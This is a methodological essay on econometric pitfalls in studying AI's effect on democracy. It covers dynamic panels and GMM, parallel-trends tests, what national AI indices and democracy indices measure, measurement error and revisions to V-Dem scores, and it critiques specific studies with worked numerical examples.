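Without a control for income, countries with and without AI both gain 2 points on average, and the estimate is correctly zero. With the control, the regression compares countries only with others that had the same income growth. Among fast-growing countries, those with AI gain 2 points on average and those without gain 4, because a country that grew fast without AI must have had a reforming government. Adding the control therefore changes the estimate from zero to −2.

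A similar problem may affect the survey of 47 countries. The coefficient on democracy falls from −0.133 to −0.034 when AI literacy is the only control. If people who accept AI use it more and so learn more about it, AI literacy is partly a result of acceptance, and the smaller coefficient isn't necessarily the better estimate.

It is safer to control for income from before AI spread, for example in 2015. This number never changes, so the country constants would absorb it unless researchers let its effect differ by year. Rich and poor countries can then follow different paths.

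Income in 2020 may affect AI adoption in 2021, which may then affect income in 2022. A regression of democracy on adoption is confounded if it omits income, but controlling for income removes the part of AI's effect that runs through it. Inverse probability weighting can address this problem. It gives more weight to countries whose level of adoption was unlikely given their history, so that past income is no longer related to adoption, and it leaves later income out of the outcome regression. But it works only if researchers have measured everything that affects both adoption and democracy.

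Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues calculated how strong unmeasured confounding would have to be to explain away their positive link between readiness and e-government. They used Oster's δ, which compares the importance of unmeasured factors with that of the measured controls. They report that δ would have to exceed 1, which they call exceptionally strong confounding. But a value just above 1 means only that the unmeasured factors matter slightly more than the controls, and the quality of a country's administration could easily matter that much.

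### Last year's score as a control

If governments adopt AI because their democracy score fell last year, it makes sense to control for last year's score:

Y_it = ρY_i,t−1 + βX_it + α_i + γ_t + ε_it

Economists call this a dynamic panel model. ρ (rho) measures how much of a country's score carries over from one year to the next, and it is usually high for democracy.

Unfortunately, the country constants bias ρ. A lucky year in 2020 raises the country average that the regression subtracts, so it lowers the adjusted score for 2019. The adjusted score for 2019 is then negatively related to the error for 2020, which it is supposed to help predict. Nickell showed in 1981 that, with many countries and T years, the bias is approximately

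−(1 + ρ) / (T − 1)

With ρ = 0.8 and T = 10, the bias is about −1.8 / 9 = −0.2, so a researcher would estimate ρ at about 0.6. With five years of data, the bias is about −0.45. Adding more countries doesn't reduce it, but 30 years of data would shrink it to about −0.06.

The error in ρ also distorts the estimated long-run effect of AI. In this model, a permanent one-point rise in AI eventually changes the score by β / (1 − ρ). If β is −0.1, the long-run effect is −0.5 with the true ρ but −0.25 with the estimated one. The estimate of β will also be biased if AI adoption is related to last year's score.

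Random effects don't solve the problem. Adding a lagged outcome to a random-effects model usually leads to severe bias (Allison 2015). The model assumes that a country's lasting traits are uncorrelated with the predictors. That can't hold here, because those traits affect every year's score, including last year's, which is now a predictor.

### What system GMM assumes

The generalized method of moments (GMM) is another way to estimate dynamic panels. The Arellano-Bond version subtracts each country's equation for the previous year from its equation for the current year, which removes the country constants. The change in last year's score is still correlated with the new error, so the method uses scores from two or more years ago as instruments for that change. These instruments are valid if a country's original errors are uncorrelated across years.

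These instruments are weak when scores are persistent. If a democracy score moves like a random walk, its 2018 level barely predicts its change from 2018 to 2019. Weak instruments leave estimates biased and can make the usual confidence intervals far too narrow.

System GMM adds the original equation in levels and uses past changes as instruments for current levels. This helps when scores are persistent, but it requires that past changes be unrelated to a country's lasting traits. That assumption fails if countries with permanently better administrations raised their AI scores faster than others, and there are good reasons to think some did.

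Too many instruments cause another problem. If researchers use every available lag, one variable supplies (T − 1)(T − 2) / 2 instruments in the differenced equation. That is 36 instruments for ten years of data and 276 for 25 years. The African governance panel covers 25 years but only 53 countries. So many instruments reproduce the original variable almost exactly, including the part related to the errors, and the bias returns. The Hansen test, which checks whether the instruments imply consistent estimates, also loses its ability to detect bad ones. Researchers can limit the lags or combine instruments, and a common rule of thumb is to have fewer instruments than countries.

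*Digital Readiness and Growth* (Benmimoun, 2026) used fewer instruments (17) than countries (44) in a panel of African countries from 2020 to 2024, and found no significant effect of AI readiness on GDP. But the coefficient on last year's GDP was 1.037 (standard error 0.007). A value above 1 means that differences between countries grow without limit, but system GMM assumes a stable process.

Benmimoun also read an insignificant Hansen test (p = 0.223) as showing no sign of weak instruments, but the test assesses whether instruments are valid and can't show whether they are strong. One of the instruments was the overall readiness index itself, so the analysis assumed that readiness is unrelated to countries' lasting traits, which is a large part of what is in dispute.

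Even valid lagged instruments don't guarantee a sensible average when effects differ between countries. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Linear Dynamic* (2024) derives extra conditions under which Arellano–Bond-type estimators give every effect a positive weight. *Lags as Instruments* considers the simpler practice of instrumenting this year's treatment with last year's, which works much better if last year's treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. That condition is doubtful for AI because surveillance systems stay in use for years.

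### Trends before adoption

An insignificant test for different trends before adoption is weak evidence that the trends were the same. Suppose AI has no effect, but adopters lose half a point a year on a democracy index relative to other countries, both before and after they adopt it. With the year just before adoption as the reference, the event-study coefficient for two years before adoption is +0.5. If its standard error is 0.6, the test will be significant only about 13 percent of the time. Four years after the reference year, the same drift will look like a 2-point loss caused by AI.

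Selecting only studies that pass the test can increase the bias. The test is most likely to miss an existing decline when adopters' scores happen to be unusually high in the reference year. Later scores are compared with that year, so the apparent harm becomes even larger. In *Pretest with Caution*, Roth (2022) ran simulations based on recent papers in leading economics journals and found that both problems matter in practice.

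Researchers can more usefully ask how large a violation of parallel trends would change the conclusion. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, propose using the years before adoption as a benchmark. The researcher assumes that the departure from parallel trends between consecutive years after adoption is at most M times the largest such departure before adoption.

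Suppose a study estimates that an AI strategy raised a democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.05 in the first year. The largest deviation between adopters and other countries in any earlier year was 0.02. If M is 1, meaning that the first-year deviation without the strategy could have been as large as 0.02, the effect is between 0.03 and 0.07. The sign of the effect becomes uncertain when M reaches 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5.

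Deviations can add up over time, so later effects are less certain even if the estimate stays at 0.05:

| Year after adoption | Range with M = 1 | M at which the sign becomes uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.03 to 0.07 | 2.5 |
| Second | 0.01 to 0.09 | 1.25 |
| Third | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.83 |

These ranges ignore sampling error. If the first-year estimate had a standard error of 0.02, its sign would already be uncertain at about M = 1. Rambachan and Roth's full method accounts for sampling error in the confidence interval.

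If adopters and non-adopters were already diverging steadily, a researcher can instead extend the earlier slope and limit how much it may change. If adopters had been gaining 0.02 a year on non-adopters before adoption, the first-year effect would be 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. Letting the slope change by up to 0.01 gives a range of 0.02 to 0.04.

Choosing M requires judgement about what else was happening around adoption. Many countries published AI strategies shortly before the pandemic, and a few calm years before adoption are a poor guide to how far countries' paths could diverge during the pandemic.

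*Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (Callaway and Tsyawo, 2023) tries to model the diverging trends directly. The method allows a world event, such as a pandemic, to affect countries to different degrees, and uses the different adoption dates to estimate the pattern. If there is one such pattern, the method needs at least two years of data from each country before adoption. It can't correct for a coup or a crackdown that happens in one country when it adopts AI.

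### Countries missing from the sample

The choice of countries can also bias comparisons. Chehoudi's sample contains only countries that had published an AI strategy by 2023. It therefore excludes Afghanistan, where democracy collapsed when the Taliban took power in 2021. Leaving out low-AI countries with steep democratic declines makes the low-AI group look more stable and AI look more harmful.

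Restricting the sample to adopters can also link unrelated causes, as controlling for income did. Suppose governments publish AI strategies either because they have capable administrations or because their leaders want to use AI for political control. Among countries with strategies, those without capable administrations must then have leaders who want that control. If such leaders weaken democracy and capable administrations have higher AI scores, AI will appear to protect democracy in this sample even if it has no effect.

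Restricting the years also changes which countries the results cover. Difference-in-differences methods drop countries already treated in the first year, because the panel has no data on them before treatment. A panel that starts in 2019 would therefore drop all the 2017 adopters, and its results would apply only to governments that adopted later.

Missing data can have a similar effect. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues assembled up to 899 country-years, but their main panel model used only a little over half of them, partly because it required the previous year's readiness and partly because they dropped incomplete records. Their cross-section also left out some very small and conflict-torn states. These gaps are probably not random, because conflict both damages institutions and interrupts data collection.

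Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the sample based on facts that predate AI, for example by including every country that had more than a million people in 2015. They can then compare the earlier democracy trends of countries that dropped out of the sample with those of countries that stayed.

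## What do national AI indices measure?

A regression on an "AI score" estimates the effect of whatever that score records. Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes*, covers nine AI indices, and they record quite different things. Five are worth separating:

- Capability is what a country's companies and researchers can build.
- Readiness is the set of conditions thought to help a country use AI, such as skills and infrastructure.
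- Adoption is how much people, firms or governments actually use it.
- Exposure is how much of a country's work current AI could affect, whether or not anyone there uses it.
- Policy is what the government has published, funded or made law.

A country can rank high on one AI measure and low on another. Oxford Insights' latest Government AI Readiness Index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) gives Egypt 100 points out of 100 for policy capacity and Switzerland 39. The exposure estimates in *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) put Switzerland well ahead, at 0.335 to Egypt's 0.254.

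### The main measures

The Government AI Readiness Index mostly measures readiness, but it also mixes in policy, capability and adoption. One of the six pillars in its 2025 edition, Public Sector Adoption, also counts how well a government delivers online services, so it is a poor measure of how much AI the state uses. China scores 49 on it, below Bhutan (73) and Bangladesh (83), although China's government almost certainly uses far more AI than either. This pillar would badly mislead a researcher studying surveillance.

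The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) AI Preparedness Index is another readiness measure. Its inputs include the price of internet access, the number of secure servers and the reliability of the postal service, none of which is specific to AI. The World Bank dates the index to 2023. If a researcher has scores for only one year, the country constants in a TWFE regression absorb them.

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool mainly measures capability. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, describes it as tracking research output, notable AI models and research on responsible AI in 36 countries. AI patents also measure capability. Gonzales (2023), in *Implications of AI innovation on economic growth*, counts them from 1970 to 2019 by searching patent texts, and acknowledges that the count may not fully capture AI's effect on growth. A patent shows where someone invented something, but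 people may use it far from there.

Adoption data come mostly from AI companies, and the three main sources measure different things. Anthropic publishes use of its chatbot, Claude, per 100,000 working-age people. Low Claude use in a country may simply mean that people prefer a competitor or that Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there. OpenAI publishes only a ranking of countries by ChatGPT messages per person, so a researcher can see whether a country overtook others but not whether its use grew. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use any of 19 generative AI services, based on visits to their sites and apps. None of the three sources covers police camera networks or tax offices' fraud-detection systems.

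Data on governments' own use of AI are limited. The AI maturity score in the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* combines actual use with strategies and oversight bodies, so a new ethics board could raise the score without any change in use. The score also has no data for Germany or the United States. Public First surveyed 3,335 public sector workers in ten countries. With about 300 respondents per country, a share near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points even if the sample is random, so the survey would miss most year-to-year changes.

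| Measure | Mainly records | What raises the score | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | Readiness, with some policy, capability and adoption | Strategies, infrastructure, online services, an AI industry | 195 (2025 edition) |
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | Readiness | Internet access, skills, regulation, innovation | 174 |
| Stanford AI Vibrancy | Capability | Research, notable models | 36 |
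| AI patents | Capability | Patents that match a text search | Depends on the database |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft data | Adoption | Use of chatbots and similar services | 88 to 114 in Murugan and colleagues' analysis |
| Murugan and colleagues' index | Exposure | More people in jobs that AI could affect | 141 |
| First national AI strategy | Policy | Publishing a document | More than 80 by mid-2025 |

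### When the method changes and the country doesn't

An index can also move because its compilers changed the method. In this invented example, nothing changes in either country, but the compilers stop weighting infrastructure and policy equally and give infrastructure three times the weight of policy.

| Country | Policy | Infrastructure | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 90 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
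| W | 50 | 90 | 70 | 80 |

W's AI score has risen by 20 points relative to V's. If W's democracy score happened to fall by 2 points relative to V's in the same year, TWFE would estimate a change of −0.1 democracy points per point of AI score. The year constants don't prevent this, because they remove only the average change, which is zero here.

The readiness index has changed far more than this. The 2024 edition scored 188 countries on 40 indicators, according to the Tashkent Times (2025). UCLA's *Data Critique* explains that the final score was a simple average of three pillars, meant to show how ready governments were to use AI in public services. For 2025, Iida and colleagues moved to 195 countries, 69 indicators and six pillars, and broadened the question to how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". The new score can't be a simple average of the pillars, because Denmark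 would then score 80.0 and China 77.2, yet Denmark ranks 11th and China 8th.

China had been 23rd a year earlier. Iida and colleagues attribute its rise to a growing evidence base and say that limited transparency still makes the country hard to assess from outside. So China probably rose partly because the compilers had more information about it.

Governments and news sites still report such moves as progress. In WINWIN AI Center of Excellence's *+14 spots in a year* (2025), Ukraine's government announced that the country had risen 14 places "in just one year". Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* credits a 16-place rise to stronger policies, better infrastructure and wider use of AI. Both countries may have improved, but comparing their 2024 and 2025 ranks can't separate improvement from the effect of the new method.

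In January 2026, Oxford Insights replaced the scores it had published in December 2025 after finding that they were wrong. The Philippines moved up to 43rd from 49th, the rank reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025). Vietnam went from 57th to 45th, and China from 6th to 8th. The Philippines' governance score alone rose from 70.84 to 83.34. On a simple average of the six pillars, the corrections added 2.8 points to the country's total. A typical country's score moved by only about 2.5 points around its own average in Zakharkina's panel, so a correction of this size could overwhelm the changes that TWFE relies on. The 2023 edition was also reissued within two weeks, though *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) describes those corrections as minor.

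Zakharkina's data end in 2024, so they avoid the largest break, but extending the panel with the 2025 scores would introduce it. The index used in the study of African governance has a similar problem. Its publisher, the UN's trade and development body UNCTAD (2025), warns readers not to compare its latest rankings with earlier ones, because the data, the weights and the number of countries have changed. Joining successive editions is safe only if the publisher has recalculated the old scores with the new method. Otherwise, researchers can rebuild the index from indicators that exist in every year, using the same weights throughout. Ranks are worse than scores for comparing years, since a country can fall in rank just because seven more countries were added.

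### Shared ingredients

An AI index and an outcome index sometimes contain the same data. In *E-government development*, Spivakovskyy, Kesoyan and colleagues (2026) regressed the UN's E-Government Development Index on the AI readiness index for 170 countries in 2020, 2022 and 2024, and concluded that AI readiness drives better e-government. They transformed both scores first, and with a separate constant for each country, the coefficient on the transformed scores is 0.17 (p < 0.001). In the original units, ten more points of readiness go with about 0.03 more on the 0-to-1 e-government index.

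Telecommunications infrastructure is one of the UN index's three parts (UN DESA, 2024). The 2024 readiness index also used this part as an input, according to UCLA's summary.

Suppose telecommunications makes up a third of the e-government score and a tenth of the AI score (the tenth is invented). One country builds a mobile network that raises its telecommunications index by 30 points, and another builds nothing. The first country's e-government score rises by 10 points and its AI score by 3. The regression gives 10 / 3, or about 3.3 e-government points per point of AI score, although nobody has used any AI.

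The real overlap is smaller. Telecommunications was one of 40 readiness indicators, so it probably explains only part of the 0.17. But Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues note that both indices also measure human capital, so better schooling could raise both. Spivakovskyy and colleagues could have checked the effect of the overlap by using only the online services component as the outcome and removing the shared data from the readiness score.

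They also ran a regression that adds each country's average readiness, found a coefficient of −0.003 on it, and inferred that reforms within countries matter and inherited advantages don't. But a country's average never changes, so a model with country constants can't estimate a coefficient for it. The variable may instead be an average across countries in each year, which would fit their remark that it duplicates the year constants. If so, it roughly controls for the worldwide trend, and the 0.17 estimate held when it was included, but its coefficient doesn't measure differences between countries. The slope between countries must be steeper than the slope within them, since the random-effects coefficient, which blends the two, is about 0.35.

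A second panel used Stanford's Vibrancy score for 36 countries in 2018, 2020 and 2022. The random-effects coefficient was 2.55 (p < 0.001). It was 0.24 with country fixed effects and −0.41 with both country and year fixed effects, and neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. Stanford's score depends more on research and models, so it probably overlaps less with the e-government index, though a panel this small could also miss a real link.

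Overlap between indices can be hard to spot. The World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index includes all three parts of the UN index, according to the Bank's *2025 GTMI Online Survey Guidance Note* (2025). Any AI index that used the GovTech score would therefore include the UN index without listing it as a source.

The 2025 readiness index creates a more serious overlap for studies of democracy. Iida and colleagues write that their measures capture whether AI's benefits come while people's rights are upheld and "social institutions are not being eroded". That makes sense in a guide for governments, but if a government jails its critics and loses readiness points for it, a regression of democracy on readiness will make readiness appear to protect democracy.

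### When indices agree

Researchers often defend an AI index by showing that it agrees with others. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues found correlations of 0.74 to 0.89 between readiness and four other measures, and interpret the agreement as evidence of a common "AI capacity". The 0.89 is with the UN's e-government index, which they acknowledge is partly a component of readiness. Another of the four, the number of fixed broadband subscriptions, doesn't measure AI. Since it also correlates strongly with readiness, the common factor could easily be general development. Rich, well-administered countries tend to have faster internet, better online services and more engineers.

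Agreement also depends on which indices one compares. Levy Yeyati found an average correlation of only 0.33 among seven indices. The two readiness measures, from Oxford Insights and the IMF, correlated at 0.93, and two indices closer to measuring capability, from Stanford and Tortoise Media, correlated at 0.88. The IMF and Stanford indices correlated at only 0.32. This may be partly because Stanford's index covers 36 countries that differ less from each other than countries worldwide do, which tends to lower correlations. Still, Estonia ranked 5th on the IMF's index and 32nd on Tortoise's, so a study's choice of index can determine whether Estonia counts as a leader.

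Murugan and colleagues tested whether an AI measure captures anything beyond general development. For each country, they multiplied the share of workers in each occupation by an estimate of how much AI could affect that occupation, and added up the results. They then checked how well this exposure score predicts adoption. The table shows R², the share of the variation in adoption between countries that each model accounts for.

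| Adoption data | Exposure alone | Income and white-collar share | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.769 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| OpenAI | 0.812 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| Microsoft | 0.611 | 0.670 | 0.671 |

AI exposure adds almost nothing to a prediction of Claude use once the model includes income per head and the share of people in white-collar jobs. When exposure is the only predictor, a rise of 0.10 goes with a twelvefold increase in use. Adding the other two variables reduces the estimated increase to about 1 percent, with a confidence interval from less than half as much use to 2.5 times as much. Exposure and white-collar share are so closely related (R² = 0.91) that these data can't separate them well. A researcher who found that AI exposure predicts some change in institutions would have the same trouble ruling out that office work or income predicts it.

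### Why country constants magnify noise

Even a good index contains measurement error, which matters much more when a regression includes country constants. Suppose countries' average true AI scores differ with a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points. Each country's true score varies around its own average with an SD of 2, and random recording errors also have an SD of 2. These numbers are invented, but the SDs for differences between countries and for recording errors are plausible for an index on a 0-to-100 scale.

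Reliability is the share of the variance in recorded scores that reflects true differences. Variances are squared SDs, so:

- comparing countries' levels, reliability is (225 + 4) / (225 + 4 + 4), or about 98 percent;
- comparing changes within countries, it is 4 / (4 + 4), or 50 percent.

The country constants remove the between-country variance of 225 but keep all of the noise. In a regression with one predictor, random error in the predictor multiplies the coefficient by the predictor's reliability, an effect economists call attenuation. If a one-point rise in AI truly lowers the democracy score by 0.2, a comparison of levels would give about −0.197 (ignoring confounding), but the regression with country constants would give −0.1.

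Year constants can make this attenuation worse. If three quarters of the variance in true scores within countries came from a rise shared by all countries, the year constants would remove that share. The true variance would fall from 4 to 1 while the noise variance stayed at 4, so reliability would be 1 / (1 + 4) = 20 percent and the coefficient would be −0.04. A null result from a short panel may therefore mean that the index is too noisy to reveal the effect.

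A high correlation between indices does not mean that they track the same changes within countries. The levels of two indices with the variances above would correlate at 225 / 233, or about 0.97, even if their movements within countries were completely unrelated.

### Errors shared with the outcome

Measurement error that is unrelated to everything else in the model, which statisticians call classical error, shrinks an estimated association rather than reversing it. Researchers sometimes argue that measurement error can therefore only make their results look weaker. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues simulated extra noise in the readiness score and concluded that noise would shrink the association rather than reverse it, so their findings are unlikely to be false positives. This argument fails if the errors in the AI score are related to the errors in the outcome.

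That could happen quite easily. If a government stops publishing information, the compilers of an AI index may miss some of its projects, and the compilers of a governance index may mark it down for the same silence. A publicity campaign could raise both scores without changing anything else. With one predictor, the estimated coefficient is

(true effect × true variance + covariance of the two errors) / (true variance + error variance)

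If the variances are still 4 and 4 and the covariance of the errors is 2, the estimated coefficient is 2 / 8 = +0.25 when AI has no effect. When the true effect is −0.2, the coefficient is (−0.8 + 2) / 8 = +0.15, so a harm looks like a benefit. Adding more countries won't reduce this bias.

### What a strategy's date marks

A first national AI strategy has the advantage over an index of having a date, but that date only shows when a document was issued. According to the *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) from ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, plans in government strategies don't automatically have real-world effects. Iida and colleagues similarly report that many countries still lack dedicated funding for AI.

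A country can start using AI long before or long after it publishes a national AI strategy. Beraja and colleagues' data on surveillance AI begin in 2008, nine years before the first national strategies. Suppose a country publishes a strategy in 2018 and starts using AI in government in 2021, and its democracy score is 3 points lower from then on. A study of 2015 to 2020 that dates the effect from the strategy finds none. The same study extended to 2023 finds a loss of 1.5 points, the average of three years with no loss and three years with a 3-point loss. If the country had started using AI in 2014 instead, its score would already have been 3 points lower before the strategy, and neither study would find an effect.

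The strategies also differ in content. Radu compared those of 25 countries and found that some contain extensive subsidies, tax credits or procurement rules, while others merely mention such measures. Treating every strategy as the same event averages funded programmes with statements of intent. Researchers can still use strategy dates to study whether publishing a strategy tends to change something, a reasonable question for a government about to write one, but not to estimate the effects of AI itself.

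### One score, a changing technology

The technology called "AI" has also changed within the period that some panels cover. Gonzales notes that there is no single accepted definition, and lists techniques as different as rule-based expert systems and the large language models behind ChatGPT. A count of AI patents from 1970 to 2019 adds these techniques together, so a single coefficient averages over all of them. Gonzales found a clearer link between AI patents and economic growth in the later years, which might mean that newer AI matters more or that the text search identifies it better.

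Adoption data have this problem too, even over a few years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of people in one country and 10 percent in another use chatbots, in both 2023 and 2026. Better chatbots make use more harmful, so each percentage point of use lowers a country's democracy score by 0.05 points in 2023 and 0.15 in 2026. The loss grows from 2 points to 6 in the first country and from 0.5 to 1.5 in the second. The first country's loss has grown by 3 points more than the second's, but neither country's adoption rate has changed, so TWFE can't attribute the difference to AI. The year constants can't account for it either, because they are the same for both countries.

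A researcher could allow for a changing effect by letting the coefficient differ by year. In this example, that would recover the difference between −0.05 and −0.15, provided the two countries' scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

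## What do democracy and governance indices measure?

The democracy scores in these regressions are also estimates. Nobody can look up how freely people in a country discuss politics, so the compilers of democracy indices ask experts. A regression of democracy on AI therefore relates a country's AI score to what experts think of its institutions. If their opinions change even though the institutions haven't, the coefficient can change too.

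### From five opinions to one score

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) has a pool of more than 5,000 experts (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*). It aims for at least five per country for each set of questions, including at least three citizens or permanent residents. The experts work separately and pick answers from short scales. On freedom from political killings, for example, 0 means that the state kills opponents systematically and 4 means that it never kills them.

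Two experts can agree about conditions in a country and still rate it differently. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the country's true level is 1.0 on a hidden continuous scale. Mary answers 3, "mostly respected", only if the level is above 1.2, while Bob answers 3 if it is above 0.6. Mary therefore answers 2 and Bob answers 3, for an average of 2.5. If Bob retires and someone as strict as Mary replaces him, the average falls to 2, although the country's true level has not changed.

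V-Dem therefore publishes estimates from a statistical model instead of the plain average. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) estimates each expert's cut-offs together with the countries' levels. Given those cut-offs, Bob's 3 implies a level above 0.6 and Mary's 2 implies a level below 1.2, so the two answers are compatible. The model estimates the cut-offs largely from cases that many experts have rated, including short descriptions of imaginary countries. It also gives less weight to experts whose ratings look erratic.

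The software produces 1,800 plausible values, or draws, for each score. V-Dem publishes the median as the score, with an interval that contains 68 percent of the probability. The interval widens when experts disagree or when few of them have rated a country, but not when they all make the same mistake. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model "largely assumes away" systematic biases other than differences in cut-offs.

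### How the index combines the scores

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index has five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association, and freedom of expression with alternative sources of information.

index = ½ × (the five components multiplied together) + ½ × (their weighted average)

In the average, elected officials and suffrage each have a weight of 1/8, and the others have a weight of 1/4 each. The product lowers the index sharply if any component is weak, because the right to vote means little in a rigged election. The average lets strength in one component partly make up for weakness in another.

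The formula gives the same change more weight in countries with higher scores. A country that scores 0.9 on every component has an index of 0.745, and one that scores 0.4 has an index of 0.205. If freedom of expression falls by 0.1 in both, the first index falls by 0.045 and the second by 0.014. An AI tool that reduced freedom of expression equally in both countries would therefore look more than three times as harmful in the stronger democracy.

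According to Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Freedom House's analysts meet to agree on each country's scores. The Economist Intelligence Unit averages scores for five categories, based mostly on its analysts' answers and partly on opinion surveys. Neither publishes an uncertainty interval like V-Dem's.

| Index | Who decides the score | Scale | Questions on digital politics |
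|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, electoral | About five experts per question, combined by a model | 0–1 | In a separate survey |
| Freedom House | Analysts, by consensus | 0–100 | Whether people can speak without fear of surveillance |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | Analysts, plus opinion surveys | 0–10 | Political restrictions on internet access |

Freedom House's 100-point index includes a question on surveillance worth up to 4 points. A government that installs facial recognition in every public square could lose those points even if its elections, courts and newspapers did not change. A regression of the index on AI surveillance therefore partly measures a relationship that is true by definition. Removing the surveillance question from the outcome would help. The same problem arises when an AI index and a governance index share inputs.

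V-Dem's Digital Society Survey, which covers the politics of the internet and social media, isn't one of the five components of the electoral index. This makes the electoral index a better outcome for studies of AI, but the index isn't entirely independent of digital technology, because an expert who rates freedom of expression may well have online monitoring in mind.

### Have the experts become more pessimistic?

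V-Dem reports that nearly a quarter of the world's countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025. Six of the ten newest cases are in Europe and North America, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy. Many people there use AI, so any regression of democracy scores on AI use that includes 2025 will depend heavily on whether V-Dem's experts rated these countries accurately.

Reclassifying a single country can also change a global estimate substantially. Democracy Without Borders cites V-Dem's estimate that 74 percent of the world's people live in autocracies. India accounts for about 18 percentage points of that, so counting it as a democracy would lower the figure to about 56 percent.

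Little and Meng asked whether modest declines in V-Dem's and Freedom House's average scores over the previous decade reflected changes in countries or in raters. They collected indicators that require little judgement, most covering 1980 to about 2020. Ruling parties lost power about as often as they had since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit made a serious attempt to evade it in 60 of 234 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time. The number of journalists in jail had risen since about 2000, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008. An average of twelve indicators, mostly about elections and limits on leaders, was close to its highest level in 2020.

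Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between expert ratings and these indicators. Growing news coverage of democratic decline may have made experts harsher, or leaders may now weaken democracy in subtle ways that the indicators miss. Little and Meng think expert bias explains at least part of the gap. V-Dem's model wouldn't correct for this bias, because it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same. If an expert became stricter in 2016, the model would treat the lower ratings as evidence that the country had changed. But Little and Meng show only that the coverage increased, not that any expert's standards changed.

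Knutsen and other V-Dem scholars reply in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that measuring democracy always means balancing coverage of the concept against the risk of bias. Freedom House makes a similar point, since its scores include civil liberties, while Little and Meng mostly counted election results and formal rules. Little and Meng also suggested that many of the experts are based in the United States and hear the same alarming news, but Gorokhovskaia objects in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024) that this isn't true of most Freedom House analysts.

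The coverage argument is strong, as the United States illustrates. V-Dem's experts recorded a steep American decline in 2025 because power had concentrated in the presidency. Little and Meng's indicators include whether the ruling party lost the last election. The ruling party lost in 2024, so the United States looks healthy on that indicator throughout 2025.

Coppedge and colleagues tested whether V-Dem experts' personal characteristics predict their ratings, and found only that experts from the country being rated are consistently harsher. They also look for experts whose scores jump in the latest years without an obvious reason. But this screening relies partly on comparing experts with one another, so it would probably miss a shift that most of them shared.

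The most useful evidence comes from *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), in which Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable indicators to predict the scores of three existing indices. The predicted scores also show a decline, but it starts later and is milder than in some of the originals. Freedom House's recent scores fit the observable indicators particularly badly. Two of the four researchers, Gerring and Pemstein, also work on V-Dem, so these findings don't come only from its critics. If leaders have switched to subtler tactics, however, the method will understate the damage, because it relies on the old relationship between observable facts and ratings.

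Later work hasn't settled the matter. Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, note that everyone in the debate accepts that some countries are backsliding. Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, argues that Little and Meng use the wrong standard of objectivity for a concept like democracy, but that argument doesn't establish whether raters have changed.

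Maerz points out that V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their ratings, and proposes that language models supply background information with references for the experts to verify. This would make the ratings easier to audit, but AI would then help produce the outcome variable in studies of AI's effects. If the models had better information on some countries than others, the year constants wouldn't remove the resulting errors.

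### When raters react to AI

General pessimism among experts can bias a regression, because the index formula makes it unlikely to lower every country's index equally. The year constants absorb only a drop that is the same in every country. Suppose that experts everywhere mark freedom of expression down by 0.1, although nothing has changed. As calculated above, the index falls by 0.045 in the stronger democracy and 0.014 in the weaker one. If the AI score meanwhile rose by 20 points in the first and 10 in the second, TWFE would give −0.031 / 10, or about −0.003 per point of AI, even though AI had no effect.

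Expert pessimism about AI is a worse problem than general pessimism. Suppose country K buys facial recognition cameras and its AI score rises by 10 points, while country M buys nothing. The cameras change nobody's behaviour, but K's experts have read about them and lower K's index by 0.02. The regression then estimates an effect of −0.002 per point, the same as if the cameras had lowered the index by frightening people away from protests. Adding experts wouldn't remove the bias if they read the same newspapers, and V-Dem's interval would stay narrow because they agree. Publicity about deepfakes before an election could lower ratings of clean elections in the same way.

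A researcher can look for signs of this. If K's experts also lower their ratings of whether women and men have equal access to justice, which cameras can hardly affect, they may be marking down the country in general. A score that falls when journalists reveal the cameras, rather than when the police switch them on, suggests that raters are responding to news. But citizens may also become afraid only once they learn about the cameras, so the timing alone is not conclusive.

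### Past scores that move and present scores that don't

V-Dem re-estimates its scores for each annual release, so a country's score for 2018 can change in 2026. Some revisions come from changes to the model and others from changes in who rates the country. Some of the original experts left after rating the years up to 2012, and their replacements at first rated only the years from 2005 onwards. Pemstein and colleagues warn that scores could change because of this turnover rather than events in the country. V-Dem now also asks recruits to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, which has brought their ratings closer to those of the original experts.

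Most AI panels cover these years of turnover. A study should therefore take all its scores from one release, name that release, and repeat the analysis when the next one appears. If the estimate changes a lot between releases for the same countries and years, it was probably too fragile to interpret.

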